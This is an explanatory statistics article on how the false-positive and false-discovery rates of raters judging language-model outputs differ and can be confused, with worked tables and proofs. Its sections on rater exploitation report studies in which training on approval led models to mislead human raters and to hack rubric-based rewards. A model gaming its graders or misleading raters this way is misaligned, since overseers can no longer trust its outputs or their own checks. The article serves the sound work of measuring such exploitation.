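# False-Positive Rate and False-Discovery Rate When Raters Approve Wrong Answers

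## The two rates and the names they go by

The false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate are two measures of how often raters accept a language model's wrong answers. A language model is a program that produces text, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, in response to a request. A rater is whoever judges whether that output is correct, usually a person but sometimes another model. The false-positive rate is the percentage of the wrong answers shown to raters that they accepted, and the false-discovery rate is the percentage of the answers they accepted that were wrong. Both rates count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals, so the percentages usually differ, sometimes enormously.

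### Approval as a training signal

Developers use raters' verdicts to train models as well as to check finished work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements on a set of outputs, then train a separate program, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because paying a person to judge every training output would cost too much. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Any feature of an answer that raises predicted approval becomes more common in later answers.

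Correctness enters this loop only through the raters. Because raters miss some errors, even a reward model that copied them perfectly would give higher scores to answers that are wrong in ways they tend to miss. Wen and colleagues list the known weaknesses of raters: people with little time take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that sound assertive, flatter the reader or run long. In their own pilot with programmers, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, while the reference standard averaged 34 tests per problem. A program that handles small inputs but breaks on large ones can pass the raters' tests and still fail the full set.

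Rater exploitation is a change in a model, produced by training on approval, that makes raters approve more of its comparable wrong outputs. The outputs must be comparable because a wrong answer to a hard question may be easier to miss than a wrong answer to an easy one, regardless of the training. Neither the developers nor the model (in whatever sense a model could intend something) has to intend this change. It is enough that training rewards approval and that raters approve some wrong answers.

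To find out whether exploitation has happened, researchers need a gold label for each output, which is a verdict from a source more reliable than the rater. Wen and colleagues took gold labels for questions about long passages from three to five readers who worked without a time limit, and gold labels for programs from the full set of tests. As they point out, such careful verdicts are too expensive for large-scale training, which is why training uses the weaker signal. Gold labels can also be mistaken. A program with a bug that none of the 34 tests catches is still labeled "correct", so "wrong output" means only that the gold label says the output is wrong.

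Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The natural test for exploitation is to show raters outputs from a checkpoint saved before the training on approval and one saved after it, without telling them which is which, and compare their verdicts with the gold labels. Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison and reported that the false-positive rate rose after the training.

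### Four cells and three denominators

Each output has a gold label and a rater's verdict, both yes or no, which together sort the outputs into four cells. The rater's answer may first have to be converted to a yes or no. Wen and colleagues, for example, asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an undecided rater was counted as rejecting the output. Every rate below depends on a choice like this.

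Suppose a checkpoint produces 500 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones. Raters approve 400 of the correct outputs and 200 of the wrong ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the gold label | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong by the gold label | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Approval is the "positive" verdict here, so the 200 outputs in the lower left cell are the false positives, because raters approved them and should not have. There are three natural ways to turn that 200 into a percentage.

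- The false-positive rate, *f*, divides by all wrong outputs: 200/500 = 40%.
- The false-discovery rate, FDR, divides by all approved outputs: 200/600 = 33.3%.
- The wrong-and-approved share divides by all outputs: 200/1,000 = 20%.

All three rates have the same numerator, the number of wrong answers that raters approved. In probability notation, where the bar means "given that", the false-positive rate *f* is P(approved | wrong), the FDR is P(wrong | approved), and the wrong-and-approved share is P(wrong and approved). Swapping the two sides of the bar is an old and common error. For example, someone might learn that raters approve 40% of wrong answers and conclude that 40% of approved answers are wrong.

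The wrong-and-approved share can never exceed the false-positive rate or the FDR, because its denominator is all outputs, of which the wrong outputs and the approved outputs are each only a part. The false-positive rate is higher than the FDR when raters approve more outputs than the model gets wrong (600 against 500 here), and lower when they approve fewer. The two rates are equal when those totals are equal. If raters had approved 300 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, both rates would be 40%, and readers could not tell from the numbers whether an author had mixed them up.

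The same table yields the other quantities that studies of raters report. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of outputs that are correct: 500/1,000, or 50%. The true-approval rate, *h*, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve: 400/500, or 80%. The approval rate, *q*, is the share of all outputs that raters approve, 60%, and it is the average of *h* and *f* weighted by how many outputs are correct and how many wrong:

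*q* = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*f* = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The evaluation error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs on which rater and gold label disagree, here (100 + 200)/1,000, or 30%. It counts both approvals of wrong outputs and rejections of correct ones, so it can improve even when raters approve just as many wrong answers as before. If the raters above had approved all 500 correct outputs and the same 200 wrong ones, *e* would fall from 30% to 20% and the FDR would fall to 200/700, or 28.6%, but *f* would stay at 40%. Both *e* and the FDR also change with the model's accuracy, even when raters behave as before.

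These are hard to tell apart in ordinary English. "Raters approved wrong answers 20% of the time" fairly describes the wrong-and-approved share, but many readers will take it for *f*. "Raters wrongly approved 40% of outputs" looks like a statement of *f* but is false, because the 40% covers only wrong outputs.

### Names that do not settle the denominator

Technical names are usually clearer than everyday English within a single textbook, but they differ between fields. Machine-learning texts also call the false-positive rate "fall-out", and physicians know it as one minus specificity. Scott, Bellala and Willett (2009) note in *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* that the FDR equals one minus the "positive predictive value" of medical testing and one minus the "precision" of database search. In the example, precision is 66.7%.

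Terms for error rates can change meaning between fields. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) includes a glossary for readers who know its concepts by names from other fields. Rosenblatt lists "False Alarm Rate" and "False Positives Rate" among the names for the false-discovery rate. For the same proportion in a single experiment, he gives "False Positive Ratio" and also "Fall-Out", which most machine-learning authors reserve for *f*. His "True Positive Ratio" divides by all real effects, so it corresponds to *h*, while his "True Positive Rate" divides by all claimed findings, so it corresponds to precision. He lists "Accuracy" as a name for the share of hypotheses claimed significant, which for raters would be the approval rate. Some of these entries may be slips. Rosenblatt warns that he uses "rate" for the average of a ratio and that the literature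 does not do so consistently.

A glossary can show that a name is in use, but not how often it misleads people. The best evidence on that comes from weather forecasting, where a "positive" is a forecast that an event will happen. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* defines the "false alarm ratio" as false alarms divided by all events forecast (the counterpart of the FDR), and the "false alarm rate" as false alarms divided by all cases in which no event occurred (the counterpart of *f*). Each entry includes a warning not to confuse the two. Even so, in the verbal definition of the false alarm rate the denominator is the number of "events observed", while the formula next to it uses the number of cases without an event.

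Meteorologists also confuse the two terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in the United States in 2003, but the figure was the false alarm ratio: about three warnings in four had no tornado behind them. In *Corrigendum: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, Barnes and colleagues (2009) withdrew the word "rate" and acknowledged that they had also transposed the headings of their two-by-two table. They then reviewed 26 articles that used either term in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007, and found that 10 (38%) used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They traced departures from today's usage as far back as 1965.

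Twenty-six articles from one society's journals are a small sample, and they provide no direct evidence about papers on language models. But the field had accepted definitions for both terms and peer reviewers who knew them, so it would be surprising if a younger field that draws on several disciplines did much better. Barnes and colleagues recommend that authors state how they calculate their statistics, which is good advice in any field. They also suggest calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm". These names work less well in other fields, because "probability of false alarm" is already a standard name in signal detection and machine learning for the false-positive rate, the quantity that Barnes and colleagues wanted to distinguish from the ratio.

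A classic data set from the same field shows how much the choice can matter. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. The Collaboration for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) reproduces his results on its forecast-verification pages. He forecast a tornado 100 times, and 28 of those forecasts came true. In the other 2,703 cases he forecast none, and tornadoes struck in 23 of them. His 72 false alarms are 72% of his 100 tornado forecasts but 2.6% of the 2,752 cases in which no tornado occurred.

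The same 72 mistakes thus give two rates that differ by a factor of more than 27, which is the ratio of their denominators, 2,752 to 100. In the example with 1,000 outputs, that ratio is only 600 to 500, so the two rates are close enough to be confused. Finley's table corresponds to raters who seldom approve anything, judging a model that is almost always wrong (51 correct outputs in 2,803). The overall error rate is not useful in such a case. Finley got 96.6% of his forecasts right, but a critic pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

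An author can also change the name of a quantity from one paper to the next. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) used "false discovery rate" for the probability that a statistically significant result is a false positive. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, he conceded that the term might have been a mistake and that "false-positive rate" might have been better. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2017) settled on "false positive risk", which he abbreviates to FPR, the usual abbreviation for the false-positive rate. In his calculations for a well-powered test with a 5% significance threshold, 5% of the tests in which there is no effect come out significant, but about 36% of the significant results are false if only one tested effect in ten is real.

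### The false discovery rate of multiple testing

Colquhoun stopped using "false discovery rate" because the term already had a meaning among statisticians who work on multiple testing. That meaning is the best known, and it is close enough to the one that applies to raters to cause a different kind of confusion.

Multiple testing means checking many hypotheses at once. A geneticist may test several hundred thousand genetic variants for a link with some trait. For each variant, the null hypothesis is that no link exists, and she claims a discovery whenever the data lead her to reject it. Let *R* be the number of discoveries and *V* the number of false ones. The fraction *V*/*R* is the false discovery proportion of that experiment. The geneticist cannot compute it, because she does not know which of her discoveries are false. Following Benjamini and Hochberg, who introduced the idea, Rosenblatt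 defines the false discovery rate as the average of *V*/*R* over imagined repetitions of the experiment, with *V*/*R* set to zero when there are no discoveries. Statisticians have procedures that guarantee, under stated conditions, that this average stays below a level the researcher picks in advance, such as 5%.

Scott and colleagues apply the term to classification, where a rule sorts individual cases into "yes" and "no". Their false discovery rate is the probability that the true label is "no" when the rule returns "yes". If the rule is replaced by a rater and "yes" by approval, this is the FDR of the 1,000 outputs. Researchers can calculate it from gold labels, which show that 200 of the 600 approved outputs were wrong.

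A false discovery rate of 5% in a genetics paper is typically a ceiling that the researchers chose beforehand, while the 33.3% in a study of raters was measured afterwards, with no procedure to limit it. The definitions also differ when there are no discoveries. If a testing procedure returns no discoveries in half of all experiments and, in the other half, returns discoveries of which 40% are false, its false discovery rate in the multiple-testing sense is 20%, because the empty experiments count as zeros in the average. The positive false discovery rate averages only over experiments with at least one discovery, so here it is 40%. Scott and colleagues observe that the classification sense coincides with this positive version. For a rater who approves nothing, the fraction is zero divided by zero. Rosenblatt's convention would make it zero, and Scott and colleagues set it to infinity to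 penalise a rule that never finds anything. For a rater, it is more sensible to say that there are no approved outputs to assess.

The difference is clearest when a model gets every answer wrong. If raters approve any of its outputs, the FDR in the classification sense is 100%, however careful they were. The equivalent case in multiple testing is an experiment in which every null hypothesis is true. Any discovery is then false, but a procedure can still keep the false discovery rate at 5% by returning no discoveries in 95% of experiments.

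The word "reject" can also cause confusion. In hypothesis testing, rejecting the null hypothesis means claiming a discovery, so it counts as a positive result, whereas a rater who rejects an output is giving a negative one.

### When spotting the error is the positive

The positive verdict in the table can equally well be "found an error" instead of approval. Research on human oversight of AI often takes this view. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, a concept from the psychology of how people pick out a faint tone or a blip on a screen. Here the signal is problematic behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people work through programming tasks with a coding agent, a system that writes and changes code on its own. On some tasks the agent delivered correct code, on others code with a defect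 that made the checks fail visibly, and on others code with a silent defect that passed the checks. In the study's terms, participants who accepted silently defective code had missed the defect, and they were often highly confident when they accepted it.

Approving a wrong answer is a false positive if approval counts as the positive result, and a false negative, or miss, if rejection does. The name of every rate changes with the convention, as the counts from the 1,000 outputs show.

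| Quantity | Value | Name if approval is the positive | Name if spotting an error is the positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved, out of all wrong outputs | 200/500 = 40% | False-positive rate | Miss rate (false-negative rate) |
| Wrong outputs approved, out of all approved outputs | 200/600 = 33.3% | False-discovery rate | False omission rate |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of all correct outputs | 100/500 = 20% | Miss rate (false-negative rate) | False-positive rate |
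| Correct outputs rejected, out of all rejected outputs | 100/400 = 25% | False omission rate | False-discovery rate |

The false omission rate is the share of negative verdicts that are mistaken. When the positive verdict is "found an error", the negative verdict is approval, so the false omission rate is the share of approvals that are mistaken. This is the same quantity as the FDR under the approval convention. The signal detection term "correct rejection" can be confusing here, because it means that nothing was wrong and the observer raised no alarm, which for a rater means approving a correct output.

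Both conventions are reasonable. Wen and colleagues treat approval as the positive, which is natural when training rewards approval. When the rater works as an inspector, it is more natural to treat spotting an error as the positive. But the terms carry connotations from other uses. Scott and colleagues mention landmine detection, where a false positive wastes time and money and a miss may kill people. Readers used to such cases will take "false positive" to mean the less serious mistake, but when approval is the positive, a false positive lets a bad answer through.

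A "false-positive rate of 20%" for the 1,000 outputs would therefore be correct under the reversed convention, where it means the share of correct answers that raters reject. A reader who took approval as the positive would conclude that raters approve one in five wrong answers, when they actually approve two in five. By coincidence, wrong answers that raters approved also make up 20% of all outputs in this example, so checking the figure against the table would not reveal the misreading. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the rate as a question: "when the output is wrong, how often do humans consider it correct?"

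## How the false-discovery rate depends on model accuracy

The false-discovery rate (FDR) depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the raters. An accurate model gives even careless raters few wrong outputs to approve, while a weak model produces so many that careful raters can still have a high FDR. The four cells of the table show the size of this effect and the accuracy at which the FDR happens to equal the false-positive rate.

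### The formula and its odds form

Suppose a checkpoint has accuracy *a*, and raters approve a share *h* of its correct outputs and a share *f* of its wrong ones. Each cell, as a share of all outputs, is then a product of two numbers:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the gold label | *a*·*h* | *a*·(1 − *h*) |
| Wrong by the gold label | (1 − *a*)·*f* | (1 − *a*)·(1 − *f*) |

The FDR is the wrong-and-approved cell divided by the total of the "Approved" column:

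FDR = (1 − *a*)·*f* / [(1 − *a*)·*f* + *a*·*h*]

The denominator is the approval rate, *q*. For the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, where *a* is 50%, *f* is 40% and *h* is 80%, the formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33.3%.

This is Bayes' theorem applied to raters. It converts P(approved | wrong) into P(wrong | approved), which requires knowing how common wrong outputs are. Hardt and Recht (2021) give the same formula for precision, which is one minus the FDR, in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. They add that when the two classes are equally common, the FDR depends only on *f* and *h*. At 50% accuracy, it is *f*/(*f* + *h*).

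The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An FDR of 33.3% corresponds to odds of 1/2, meaning one wrong approved output for every two correct ones. Dividing the wrong-and-approved cell by the correct-and-approved cell gives

FDR/(1 − FDR) = [(1 − *a*)/*a*] · (*f*/*h*)

Here (1 − *a*)/*a* is the number of wrong outputs the model produces for each correct one, and *f*/*h* is the rate at which raters approve wrong outputs divided by the rate at which they approve correct ones. In the example, the model produces equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, and raters approve wrong outputs at half the rate of correct ones, so they approve one wrong output for every two correct ones.

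Raters who approve wrong and correct outputs equally often have an *f*/*h* of 1. Their FDR is 1 − *a*, the same as if they had approved outputs by tossing a coin. The further *f*/*h* falls below 1, the stronger the evidence their approval provides that an output is correct.

At a given model accuracy, the FDR depends only on the ratio of *f* to *h*, so very different raters can have the same FDR. Raters who approve 10% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones have the same FDR as the raters in the example at every level of accuracy, although they approve only a quarter as many wrong answers.

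### The same rater at four levels of accuracy

The table below keeps the raters fixed at *f* = 40% and *h* = 80% and varies only the accuracy of the model.

| Accuracy | Wrong outputs per correct one | Wrong-and-approved share | Approval rate | False-positive rate | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 32% | 48% | 40% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 8% | 72% | 40% | 11.1% |
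| 95% | 0.05 | 2% | 78% | 40% | 2.6% |

The FDR falls by a factor of 26 from the top row to the bottom row, although the raters judge wrong outputs the same way throughout. Real raters might judge them differently, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Most of the fall comes from the numerator, the share of outputs that are wrong and approved, which shrinks to a sixteenth. The denominator, the approval rate, grows by a factor of only about 1.6.

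The approval rate changes slowly with accuracy because raters also approve many wrong outputs, so replacing a wrong output with a correct one often leaves the verdict unchanged. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) derives this relation for raters who compare language models. In the notation used here, *q* = *f* + (*h* − *f*)·*a*, so each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the approval rate by *h* − *f* percentage points, or 0.4 points for these raters. Statisticians call *h* − *f* Youden's J.

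At high accuracy, the FDR is a poor measure of how often raters approve wrong outputs. With *h* at 80% and the model at 95% accuracy, raters who approved every wrong output would have an FDR of only 6.2%. At low accuracy, the FDR can be high even when raters approve few wrong outputs. If the model is right 20% of the time, raters who approve 10% of its wrong outputs and 80% of its correct ones have an FDR of 33.3%. The raters in the example at 50% accuracy have the same FDR, although they approve wrong outputs four times as often.

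Collot and colleagues report a real case of the same effect, in which a positive verdict meant that the rater judged a response to break safety rules. Of the 1,000 responses, 83 broke the rules. One rater caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, so 68% of that rater's positive verdicts were wrong. If half of the responses had broken the rules, the same miss rate and false-alarm rate would have made 16% of the positive verdicts wrong.

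Partly for this reason, Collot and colleagues advise against choosing raters by precision. In the odds form, however, (1 − *a*)/*a* is the same for every rater on a given set of outputs, so the FDR ranks raters by *f*/*h*, whatever the mix of correct and wrong outputs. The mix distorts the comparison only when the FDRs come from different sets, such as the outputs of two checkpoints. Sensitivity to the mix can also be useful. Hardt and Recht note that people often prefer measures such as precision when one class is much rarer than the other, because these measures account for the imbalance.

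### Where the two rates coincide

The FDR is (1 − *a*)·*f*/*q*. Dividing both sides by *f*, which is possible if raters approve at least some wrong outputs, gives

FDR/*f* = (1 − *a*)/*q*

The two rates therefore coincide only when the approval rate equals the share of wrong outputs. As accuracy rises, the share of wrong outputs falls and the approval rate of the example's raters grows, so the two lines cross once. Setting *f* + (*h* − *f*)·*a* equal to 1 − *a* and solving for *a* locates the crossing:

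*a* = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *f* + *h*) = 0.6/1.4 ≈ 43%

When a model's accuracy is about 43%, about 57% of its outputs are wrong, raters approve about 57% of outputs, and the false-positive rate and false-discovery rate (FDR) are both 40%. The FDR is higher than the false-positive rate when accuracy is below this level and lower when accuracy is above it.

The accuracy at which the two rates are equal depends on the raters. It is 18% for lenient raters with *f* = 80% and *h* = 90%, and 75% for strict raters with *f* = 10% and *h* = 30%. An author therefore cannot assume the two rates differ just because the model is weak or strong.

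Suppose an analyst writes a script to compute the false-positive rate but divides by approved outputs instead of wrong ones. She tests it on a checkpoint with 43% accuracy, and the script returns 40%, the same rate she gets by counting the cells by hand. She then runs it on a later checkpoint with 60% accuracy. The false-positive rate is still 40%, but the script returns 25% because it computes the FDR. She didn't catch the mistake earlier because she tested the script at the only accuracy where the two rates are equal.

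When the false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate are close, they can be hard to distinguish in a small study. At an accuracy of 50%, for example, the rates are 40% and 33.3%. If the sample contains only 50 wrong outputs, the measured false-positive rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is about the same as the gap between the two rates.

### Why the three rates cannot all stay the same

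The odds form links four quantities: *a*, *f*, *h* and the FDR. Solving it for *f* gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived in a different setting:

*f* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] · [FDR/(1 − FDR)] · *h*

She wrote the formula in terms of the positive predictive value (1 − FDR) and the false-negative rate (1 − *h*). For the 1,000 outputs, it gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

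The identity implies that if raters approve some wrong outputs and some correct ones, two checkpoints with different accuracy must differ in at least one of *f*, *h* and FDR.

The proof is short. Call the two accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, both above 0% and below 100%, and suppose that the checkpoints share all three rates. The odds form then holds for both, with the same left-hand side and the same *f*/*h*:

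[(1 − *a*₁)/*a*₁] · (*f*/*h*) = [(1 − *a*₂)/*a*₂] · (*f*/*h*)

Since neither *f* nor *h* is zero, *f*/*h* cancels, leaving (1 − *a*₁)/*a*₁ = (1 − *a*₂)/*a*₂. Because (1 − *a*)/*a* falls as *a* rises, it cannot take the same value at two different accuracies. Therefore *a*₁ = *a*₂, which contradicts the assumption that the accuracies differ.

Any two of the rates can stay fixed if the third gives way. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes this point for one pair: *h* and precision can match across groups with different base rates, but the false-positive rate must then differ. For the raters of the example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% leaves these options:

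| Rates that stay fixed | Rate that changes |
|---|---|
| *f* = 40% and *h* = 80% | FDR falls from 33.3% to 25% |
| *h* = 80% and FDR = 33.3% | *f* rises from 40% to 60% |
| *f* = 40% and FDR = 33.3% | *h* falls from 80% to 53.3% |

Some combinations of *h* and FDR become impossible as accuracy rises. To keep *h* at 80% and the FDR at 33.3%, raters would have to approve every wrong output at about 71% accuracy. Above that accuracy, with *h* still at 80%, the FDR falls below 33.3% even if raters approve every wrong output.

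The size of the conflict depends on the gap in accuracy. If accuracy rises only from 50% to 52% and the raters do not change, the FDR falls from 33.3% to 31.6%, a difference that few studies could detect. A paper can therefore correctly report that each of the three rates is roughly the same at two checkpoints of similar accuracy. If it reports this for checkpoints with accuracies of 50% and 80%, something is wrong with the figures.

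Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant in the United States will reoffend. Here "high risk" corresponds to approval, and the share of defendants who reoffend corresponds to accuracy. ProPublica had objected that the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and the company behind COMPAS replied that its precision was similar for both groups. Chouldechova showed that because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, similar precision meant that the error rates had to differ. The 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones, and false-negative rates of 28% and 48%. Those figures imply FDRs of about 37% and 41%. If white defendants had faced the error rates of Black defendants, their FDR would have been about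 49%. The identity shows that both sides could be right about the numbers, but which of these rates a fair score ought to equalise is a moral question that it doesn't settle.

The result has a few exceptions:

- If *f* is zero, the FDR is zero at every accuracy, so checkpoints can share all three rates. Such raters need not be perfect, since they may reject many correct outputs.
- If *h* is zero and *f* is not, every approved output is wrong, and the FDR is 100% at every accuracy.
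- If both are zero, raters approve nothing and there is no FDR to compare.
- If a checkpoint gets everything right it has no false-positive rate, and if it gets everything wrong it has no *h*.

Published versions of the theorem list different exceptions because they compare different sets of rates. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) considers groups that have the same two error rates and in which each verdict has the same meaning, and concludes that either their base rates are equal or the false-positive rate is zero in every group. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, also makes an exception for predictors that always give the same answer. For the three rates discussed here, a rater who approves everything is not an exception, because *f* and *h* are both 100% and the FDR is 1 − *a*, which changes with accuracy.

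The conflict remains when raters state how confident they are in an answer, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, instead of only approving or rejecting it. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version for such scores. Applied to raters, it concerns two checkpoints of different accuracy. Suppose the distribution of raters' confidence over correct outputs is the same at both checkpoints, and so is the distribution over wrong outputs. Suppose also that, at each level of confidence, the same share of outputs is correct at both checkpoints. Then the raters' confidence must separate correct from wrong outputs perfectly.

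### Recovering both rates from published totals

A report may give only a model's accuracy, the raters' approval rate and their evaluation error rate, *e*, without giving *f* or the FDR. These three rates are enough to fill in all four cells.

Each total is the sum of two cells:

- *e* = wrong and approved + correct and rejected
- *q* = wrong and approved + correct and approved
- *a* = correct and approved + correct and rejected

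Adding *e* and *q* counts the wrong-and-approved cell twice and each of the two "correct" cells once. Subtracting *a* removes the two "correct" cells and leaves twice the wrong-and-approved cell. Therefore

wrong-and-approved share = (*e* + *q* − *a*)/2

Dividing this share by 1 − *a* gives the false-positive rate, and dividing it by *q* gives the FDR.

For the 1,000 outputs, *e* = 30%, *q* = 60% and *a* = 50%. The wrong-and-approved share is therefore (30% + 60% − 50%)/2 = 20%, which gives a false-positive rate of 20/50 = 40% and an FDR of 20/60 = 33.3%. The other cells follow by subtraction. For example, the correct-and-approved share is 60% − 20% = 40%, so *h* is 40/50 = 80%.

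The evaluation error rate (*e*) is essential because accuracy (*a*) and approval rate (*q*) alone don't show how often raters make mistakes. The difference *q* − *a* equals the share of outputs that raters wrongly approved minus the share they wrongly rejected, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which deals with language models acting as raters, includes an example in which the approval rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. For the raters in this section, the switch comes at about 67%. At that point they approve 67% of outputs and 67% of outputs are correct, which looks like flawless judgement, yet they approve 40% of the wrong ones and *e* is about 27%.

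The three totals must describe the same outputs and the same verdicts. If a report measures accuracy on a whole benchmark and approval on a sample of it, the formula mixes two populations. The formula also fails if undecided raters count as rejecting in *q* but are left out of *e*. The wrong-and-approved share must be at least zero and no larger than either 1 − *a* or *q*. A result outside these limits means that the totals do not describe the same outputs and verdicts, though a result inside them does not prove that they do.

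Rounding matters more as the model becomes more accurate. If a report rounds all three totals in the example to whole percentages, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 41%. At 95% accuracy, the same raters would have *e* = 21% and *q* = 78%, and the same rounding would allow a false-positive rate from about 28% to 50%. The range is wider because only about 2% of outputs are both wrong and approved, and dividing that share by the 5% that are wrong multiplies any error in it by 20. The FDR is the same share divided by the 78% of outputs that are approved, so its range is only about 1.6% to 3.5%.

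A different route is available when researchers know *f* and *h* from an earlier sample with gold labels but have only an approval rate for new outputs. Solving the equation for the approval rate gives the accuracy:

*a* = (*q* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two authors who published it in 1978. If this section's raters approve 72% of outputs, the implied accuracy is 32/40, or 80%, and the FDR is 11.1%. This calculation requires no new gold labels. Dividing by *h* − *f* magnifies errors, so here an error of one percentage point in the measured approval rate changes the estimated accuracy by 2.5 points. The method fails when *h* and *f* are equal, because the approval rate is then the same at every accuracy. It also assumes that *f* and *h* are the same for the new outputs as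 for the old, which is doubtful after training on approval because rater exploitation would raise *f*.

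## How the two rates exaggerate or hide rater exploitation across checkpoints

Researchers look for rater exploitation by comparing a rate at an early checkpoint with the same rate at a later one. Training usually changes the model's accuracy between the two, and the false-discovery rate (FDR) depends on accuracy. The FDR can therefore rise when raters judge as they did before, and it can fall while they approve a larger share of the wrong outputs. An author who quotes the FDR for one checkpoint and the false-positive rate for the other can report a large change where there was none.

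The five invented cases below cover these possibilities. In each pair of figures, the earlier checkpoint comes first.

| Case | Accuracy (*a*) | False-positive rate (*f*) | True-approval rate (*h*) | What the report quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 80%, 80% | FDR 11.1%, FDR 33.3% |
| 2 | 50%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 80%, 80% | FDR 33.3%, FDR 15.8% |
| 3 | 80%, 80% | 40%, 40% | 80%, 80% | FDR 11.1%, *f* 40% |
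| 4 | 50%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 80%, 80% | *f* 40%, FDR 15.8% |
| 5 | 50%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 80%, 50% | FDR 33.3%, FDR 44.4% |

### "The FDR rose, so the model learned to fool raters"

Written out in full, this inference has three premises:

1. A larger share of approved outputs is wrong at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one.
2. If so, raters now approve a larger share of the wrong outputs.
3. If raters approve a larger share of the wrong outputs, training on approval taught the model to fool them.

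Premise 1 is a measurement. Premise 2 is false because it swaps P(wrong | approved) for P(approved | wrong). Premise 3 needs evidence that the wrong outputs are comparable and that the training caused the change, and a careful study can provide that evidence.

In case 1, the model gets worse at its task and nothing else changes. Out of 1,000 outputs, the earlier checkpoint gets 200 wrong. Raters approve 80 of these along with 640 correct ones, so the FDR is 80/720, or 11.1%. The later checkpoint gets 500 wrong, and raters approve 200 of these along with 400 correct ones, so the FDR is 200/600, or 33.3%. The FDR has tripled, but raters still approve 40% of wrong outputs. The increase is a problem for people who rely on approved outputs, but developers would be mistaken to look for errors that have become more persuasive.

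*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* warns that comparing tests by their predictive values is valid only if the condition is equally common in both populations. In its example, 18% of a test's positive results are wrong when half the population has the condition, and 81% are wrong when only 5% has it. Comparing checkpoints by false-discovery rate has the same problem when their accuracy differs, because the share of correct answers corresponds to how common the condition is.

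Accuracy sometimes falls during training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write code, using other models as raters to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The gold labels came from running the tests. With the smaller of two raters, the trained model's score on held-out problems (roughly the share of tests passed) peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. If accuracy on the outputs the rater judged had fallen by the same amount, the odds that an approval was wrong would have risen by about 27% without any change in the rater. Plesner and colleagues charted precision, which is one minus the FDR, and they warn that it can change because the model's quality changes. They say that comparing the raters themselves would require giving both the same outputs.

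Premise 2 fails even when accuracy is equal. In case 5, accuracy stays at 50% and raters still approve 200 of the 500 wrong outputs, but they approve only 250 of the correct ones instead of 400, perhaps because the later checkpoint explains them badly. The FDR therefore rises to 200/450, or 44.4%. Overall approval falls from 60% to 45%, which would be odd if the model had learned to win approval.

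In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. Another model, the rater, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that the answer should mention. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the rater had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. With a weak rater, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

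The exploitation rate is an FDR restricted to new approvals, so it depends on how many real improvements the model is still making. Suppose an early check finds 61 deserved new approvals and 39 undeserved ones, and a later check finds 21 deserved and 39 undeserved. The rate rises from 39% (39/100) to 65% (39/60), which matches the rise in medicine, even though the number of undeserved approvals is unchanged.

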